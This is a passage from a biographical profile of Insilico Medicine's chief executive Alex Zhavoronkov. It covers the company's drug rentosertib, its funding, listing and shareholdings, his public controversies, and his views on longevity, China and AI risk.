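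To tell the two apart, researchers would have to give the drug to people without fibrosis and see whether they develop fewer diseases of old age or live longer. Zhavoronkov estimates that proving an anti-aging effect would take a decade. Feng Ren, the company's co-chief executive, sounded more hopeful at a forum in Macau the day after publication, saying that "we might have a chance to stop biological aging".

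### Funding and the growth in China

Insilico shifted its base to Asia well before rentosertib reached patients. In September 2019 it raised $37 million from investors including Qiming Venture Partners, Baidu and WuXi AppTec. By then Zhavoronkov was running the company from its Hong Kong headquarters, while Zhu remained in Maryland, according to BioBuzz's *Maryland Startup Developing AI-Enabled Drug Discovery Technology, Insilico Medicine, Just Raised $37M* (2019). HKSTP, which runs Hong Kong's science parks, says the local unit aims to help Chinese drug companies skip years of research, in line with government policy on new medicines. Zhavoronkov said in 2023 that he had moved research and development to China to use its state-funded laboratories and large scientific workforce.

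The company was also leaving Russia during this period. Its Russian subsidiary had joined the Skolkovo technology park in 2016 and won a grant of about 90 million roubles there. Insilico had disposed of the subsidiary by October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It opened a regional headquarters in Abu Dhabi in February 2023.

Insilico received larger investments after the DDR1 paper. It raised $255 million in 2021, in a round that included Warburg Pincus and Sequoia Capital, and another $60 million in 2022. In 2024 it moved its headquarters from New York to Cambridge, Massachusetts. Banker & Tradesman reported that the company leased 3,000 square feet there for 15 executives in finance, business development and marketing.

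In 2020 Insilico spun off its work on aging clocks as Deep Longevity, with Zhavoronkov as founder and chief longevity officer. Regent Pacific, a Hong Kong investment company that Jim Mellon had co-founded, bought the new firm later that year. Mellon was already an investor in Insilico.

### The Hong Kong listing

Insilico applied to list on the Hong Kong exchange in June 2023 and again in March 2024. Both applications lapsed, as they do after six months unless the company completes the process or renews the application. Insilico applied again in May 2025, and its shares began trading on 30 December.

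According to the draft prospectus, Insilico's revenue rose from $30.1 million in 2022 to $85.8 million in 2024. Drug discovery and development, which included licensing drug candidates to other companies, brought in 93% of the 2024 total, while software brought in only $4 million. Insilico did not yet have a drug on sale.

Insilico put the total value of three licences at more than $2 billion, but most of the money in such contracts arrives only if a drug passes later trials or sells. Its revenue from all sources over three years was $167 million. In March 2026 Eli Lilly signed an agreement with Insilico worth up to $2.75 billion, of which $115 million, or about 4%, was payable upfront.

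Ren leads the drug research and development that most of this income depends on. He is the first author of the 2024 paper on TNIK and rentosertib, and the hospital team under Xu ran the phase 2a trial. Zhavoronkov founded the company, helped lead its early work on generative chemistry and has run it as chief executive through the funding rounds and the listing. He deserves much of the credit for Insilico's existence and direction, but a much larger group developed rentosertib.

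## Present posts and public profile

### Chairman and chief executive

Insilico has two chief executives. Insilico Medicine's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists Zhavoronkov, under his legal name, as chairman, executive director, CEO and chief business officer, and Feng Ren as CEO and chief scientific officer. The company's governance page calls Ren "Co-CEO", so press reports that call Zhavoronkov co-CEO are accurate enough. Ren took up the post in June 2022, and by that autumn he was leading drug discovery while Zhavoronkov led software development, according to proto.life. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who advises Insilico, still worried then that Zhavoronkov was too central to the company.

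In mid-2026 Insilico had 333 employees and consultants. It made a profit of $35.5 million in the first half of the year, after a loss of $19.2 million in the same period of 2025. The profit may not last, because most of the revenue comes from individual licences and collaborations, and the company warns that it cannot predict future income.

Zhavoronkov does not own enough shares to control Insilico. At the end of 2025 he held 7.64% of the company's shares and voted another 0.73% by proxy for Alex Aliper and two other shareholders. Six months later both figures were slightly lower.

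| Holder | Shares, 30 June 2026 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Zhavoronkov, own shares | 42,583,500 | 7.40% |
| Zhavoronkov, votes by proxy | 4,060,000 | 0.71% |
| Warburg Pincus funds | 46,383,400 | 8.05% |
| Temasek | 29,907,720 | 5.19% |
| Feng Ren, mostly options and share awards | 8,740,820 | 1.52% |

Zhavoronkov probably didn't sell any shares. Early in 2026 Insilico issued 14.2 million extra shares under an option it had given the banks running its listing, and staff received about 3.2 million more by exercising their own options. Without those new shares, his present holding would be about 7.6% of the company. The Warburg Pincus funds own more shares than he does, but with the proxies he has about 260,000 more votes than they do.

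Zhavoronkov's own shares were worth about HK$1.02 billion at the listing price of HK$24.05, so he has a large financial interest in how the public sees Insilico's work on aging. According to Vincent, the share price rose 11% in the two days after the company announced its aging-clock results in September 2026.

### The Buck Institute

Zhavoronkov became an adjunct professor at the Buck Institute for Research on Aging, in California, in February 2018 and continued to run Insilico. Insilico announced the appointment, and insideHPC reproduced the announcement in *Dr. Alex Zhavoronkov Joins Buck Institute to fight Aging with AI* (2018). His role was to "help support the AI efforts" at an institute with a great deal of biological data. The announcement does not mention a laboratory, teaching duties or a time commitment.

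Six months later, the Buck Institute's *Three leaders in longevity biotechnology form a research collaboration* announced a joint project with Insilico and one of its investors, Juvenescence. Zhavoronkov was an adjunct at the institute and chief executive of Insilico. The three organisations set up a new firm, Napa Therapeutics, to sell whatever came of the project. Napa built on research by Eric Verdin, the institute's president, on NAD, a molecule that cells need to turn food into energy. Insilico was to use its software to find molecules that act on a new target in this area, and stood to earn more than $100 million if the programme succeeded.

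He may no longer be an adjunct professor at the Buck Institute. A January 2025 copy of the institute's faculty page, *A mission-driven community of investigators*, lists him as "Adjunct Professor, Artificial Intelligence". By May 2026 the institute had removed him and three of the other nine adjuncts from the page, which looks more like a general tidying of the list than a decision about him. A 2026 speaker biography from the Milken Institute, which runs conferences on finance and health, still gives him the title, but such biographies are often out of date.

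Even the 2025 listing is weak evidence that he was active there. It describes the 2019 edition of his annual conference as the sixth, so nobody had updated it for years. It also lists him as a co-founder of the Biogerontology Research Foundation, though he joined its board shortly after it began.

### ARDD

The conference is the Aging Research and Drug Discovery meeting, or ARDD, which brings together university scientists, drug companies and investors. It began as a small gathering in Basel, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The 2026 meeting is the thirteenth, which suggests that the first was in 2014, the year Zhavoronkov founded Insilico. The meeting later moved to Copenhagen, and the organizers chose Boston for 2026. The 2026 programme covers basic research, clinical trials, regulation and investment.

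Insilico's investor site calls Zhavoronkov a co-organizer of ARDD, while the Milken Institute's biography says he founded it. He probably did found it. Kristen Fortney, who runs the biotechnology firm BioAge, credited him with creating ARDD and said he persisted until academic and industry leaders came. She was also a consultant to Insilico, so she was not a neutral source.

He runs the ARDD meeting with others. At the 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, he shared the opening welcome with three other chairs, two of them from the University of Copenhagen, according to the programme (ARDD, 2025). The university's rector spoke first. Morten Meldal, who shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, gave the first lecture the next morning, on the proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease.

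Zhavoronkov also uses the meeting to recruit. His Inspire Longevity programme invites school students to ARDD and gives them mentors and software. In 2022 one group used PandaOmics, which Insilico sells, to look for new drug targets in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Zhavoronkov told proto.life that the software was so simple that "kids can use it". The work helped the students and was also good advertising for PandaOmics.

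### Writing and speaking

Zhavoronkov has written regularly for Forbes and has a newsletter, Forever.AI. He also developed free online courses for doctors on the biology of aging. In October 2022 he published a "longevity pledge", promising to give "everything I have now, and what I will get in the future" to extending healthy life. The pledge covers this educational work along with ARDD, drug discovery, aging clocks and international cooperation.

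The 2018 announcement of Zhavoronkov's Buck post credited him with more than 90 papers since 2012. By 2026 the figure was above 300, or roughly 26 more a year. Most must be team efforts. He told proto.life that Insilico publishes partly to popularize and validate its methods, but said it would be "stupid" to reveal exactly how PandaOmics scores its targets. Outsiders therefore cannot check one of the company's main tools, though they can read much about its results.

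He has an eye for publicity, even when it is unflattering. In 2019, when he was about to stake Insilico on the drug that became rentosertib, he hired a film crew to record the company's collapse in case the drug failed. "I wanted to leave some kind of legacy," he told Albergotti (2024), in *The startup that wants to cure diseases and slow aging*.

### The beauty contest

Zhavoronkov has also drawn attention for public experiments unrelated to drugs. In 2016 he was chief science officer of Beauty.AI, an online contest in which programs judged photographs of people's faces. That September, Motherboard reported that nearly all the winners were white.

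That alone doesn't prove the programs were biased, because the result also depends on who entered. But Zhavoronkov did not defend the outcome. He attributed the ethnic bias to a lack of data, and this can certainly cause it. Suppose that 95% of the faces used to train a program are white, and that it misjudges 2% of those but 40% of all others. Its overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%,

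which looks good unless someone checks each group separately.

His explanation was reasonable but incomplete. More photographs would help with a task such as estimating age, which has a right answer. Judging beauty is harder, because if the people who choose or score the training examples prefer light skin, a larger collection will teach the program that preference more reliably. The organizers could also have tested the programs on a balanced set of faces before announcing any winners.

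According to his 2018 biography, Zhavoronkov established diversity.AI, an initiative concerned with discrimination by AI systems. The later version on the Buck Institute's site does not mention the initiative.

### ChatGPT as an author

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zhavoronkov published *Rapamycin in the context of Pascal's Wager*, one of the first peer-reviewed papers to list the chatbot as an author. The drug rapamycin suppresses the immune system and extends the lives of laboratory animals. Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is small. Zhavoronkov had ChatGPT apply the same reasoning to taking rapamycin.

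In its simplest form, the bet is worth making if

p × B > C,

where p is the chance that the drug lengthens human life, B is the number of years gained and C is the expected harm, also in years. Pascal's B is infinite, so any p above zero is enough. A drug's B is not. If rapamycin might add five years and its side effects cost 0.2 years on average, p has to exceed 4%, and only evidence from people can show whether it does. Zhavoronkov seems to agree. In a September 2025 interview with Drug Discovery Online (2025), he called rapamycin an important proof of concept in animals but described the human evidence as "very weak/nonexistent".

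Listing ChatGPT as a co-author caused more argument than the drug. Nature and Science ruled out AI authors in January 2023, on the grounds that an author must be able to take responsibility for the work. Zhavoronkov said that he had asked ChatGPT whether it should be a co-author and that it "responded with multiple compelling reasons as to why it should not", but the paper listed it anyway. The chatbot's answer shouldn't count for much, since rewording the question could have reversed it. The journals' objection is stronger, because ChatGPT cannot correct an error or answer a critic. A note describing how Zhavoronkov had used it would have told readers just as much.

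### The head-transplant video

In May 2024 a realistic animation of robots transplanting a human head onto another body spread widely on social media. MIT Technology Review reported that the operation was fictional, that Zhavoronkov had helped pay for the video, and that the patient had his face.

He does not appear to have explained publicly why he funded it, but the subject fits his interests. He had earlier suggested that people might one day extend their lives with organs from human clones grown without the capacity for thought. The conservative writer Wesley J. Smith called this monstrous in National Review in February 2023. Zhavoronkov also told proto.life that he spent his Sundays studying how to freeze and thaw living tissue, a technology he thought could be "bigger than the internet". He imagined, for example, sleeping for 50 weeks of the year and spending the other two seeing how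 the world had changed.

However, the video was realistic enough that viewers could have mistaken the operation for a real project and overestimated what surgeons can do. Surgeons still can't reconnect a severed spinal cord well enough to restore movement.

### What he expects from longevity research

Zhavoronkov has long argued that lifestyle changes can't do much about aging but new drugs could. At a conference in Singapore in July 2024, he said that many people had optimized their diet, exercise and sleep, "and they still aged, got diseases, and died", as Fortune (2024) reported. He hoped for a ChatGPT moment in longevity, a sudden advance that everyone would notice.

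That September he went further in an opinion piece for Fortune (2024), arguing that people should ask less about the dangers of longevity technology and more about why it isn't available yet. He accepted that it might save the wealthy first but did not think this was a reason to hold it back. He also expected people who could double or triple their healthy lifespans to care more about the environment and global safety, because they would live to see the consequences. This is plausible, but it is a guess, since nobody has been in that situation.

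His more recent statements are more careful. In the 2025 interview, he called on the field to publish negative results as well as breakthroughs, and to aim for therapies that make late life both better and longer. In The Wall Street Journal in September 2026, he dismissed talk that AI will soon double human lifespans. He had written about doubled lifespans himself two years earlier, but without saying when they would be achieved, so the two statements are compatible.

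Insilico's aging-clock study acknowledged that treatment of the lungs might explain its results, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. The study tried to address this by showing that protein patterns linked to age reversed in patients taking 30 mg twice a day, while patients on placebo continued to age normally by the same measure. The comparison is suggestive but does not rule out that explanation.

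### AI risk, by his own measure

Zhavoronkov told proto.life in 2022 that he considered himself part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. He disagreed with members who give priority to the risk that advanced AI could kill everyone, saying that people should not give too much weight to "low-probability existential threats like evil AI". He argued that robots might become conscious and kill you in fifty years, but "aging is going to kill you for sure". The only cause he ranked above longevity was preventing nuclear war, but he saw no practical way to work on it himself.

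His measure of success is the quality-adjusted life year, meaning a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. By his arithmetic, a drug that gave one extra year to everyone on the planet would be worth eight billion of these. He did not put a number on the risk from AI. Suppose it is 1%, and that each person has 40 healthy years left. The expected loss is

0.01 × 8 billion × 40 = 3.2 billion years.

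On these assumptions he is right, and the drug is worth two and a half times as much as removing the risk. The two are worth the same at a risk of 2.5%, and above that AI safety takes priority.

But the comparison is based on a drug that works and reaches everyone. Death from aging is certain, but that doesn't make a remedy more likely. If the drug has less than a 40% chance of success, or reaches less than 40% of the world's people, its expected value falls below 3.2 billion years. He has remarked that longevity treatments may go to the wealthy first, which would limit the drug's reach. Work on AI safety may fail too, so the comparison depends on how likely each effort is to succeed. With a 1% risk, longevity comes out ahead if its chance of success is more than 40% of the chance that safety work removes the risk.

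His position is harder to defend once future generations are counted. If researchers would have found the drug some decades later anyway, finding it sooner mainly helps people alive in the meantime, whereas extinction also prevents every later life. A single later generation of eight billion people, with 70 healthy years each, adds 5.6 billion years to the expected loss from a 1% risk, bringing the total to 8.8 billion, which is more than the drug's benefit. Someone who gives no weight to people not yet born can reject this step, but Zhavoronkov would have to state that he holds this view.

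This view is also in some tension with the rapamycin paper, which came out about a month later. Pascal's wager is an argument for taking a small chance seriously when the stakes are high enough, and the case for worrying about AI has the same form. The worry also doesn't depend on robots becoming conscious, since a capable system could be dangerous if it pursued the wrong goal.

He does not appear to have revised this view in public. His talk at the World AI Conference in July 2026 was about using AI to treat diseases and aging at the same time, according to 中华网's *Alex Zhavoronkov：AI正在重构生命科学创新链路* (2026), a promotional account on a Chinese news portal. Insilico now describes its goal as "Pharmaceutical Superintelligence". So far the products behind this phrase are fairly ordinary. They include PandaClaw, a chat-based agent with nine specialized skills for analysing biological data, and a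 service for training and testing other companies' AI models on drug research. A program could become superhuman at designing drugs without posing the risks of a system that outperforms people at everything, but Insilico is clearly betting that AI will become very powerful.

### Cooperation with China

In 2022 Zhavoronkov called limits on technological cooperation with China "a disaster" and said that politicians who impose them should lose their jobs. He thought the Western media portrayed China unfairly, and pointed to the 800 million people the country had lifted out of poverty. In a personal statement on the website of Constellation Research, a technology advisory firm, he writes that he cannot support any kind of war and that countries need to work together against disease.

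His main argument is that a drug discovered in China will save lives elsewhere. A finished drug does work the same way wherever it was discovered, but the security objection concerns the AI, data and laboratory skills that countries share along the way. He also has a business reason for his view, since Insilico does much of its research in China and has its robotic laboratory in Suzhou.

Insilico set aside HK$494 million from its listing for a later-stage trial of rentosertib in the United States, but by June 2026 it had spent none of that money and had placed its US trial application on inactive status.
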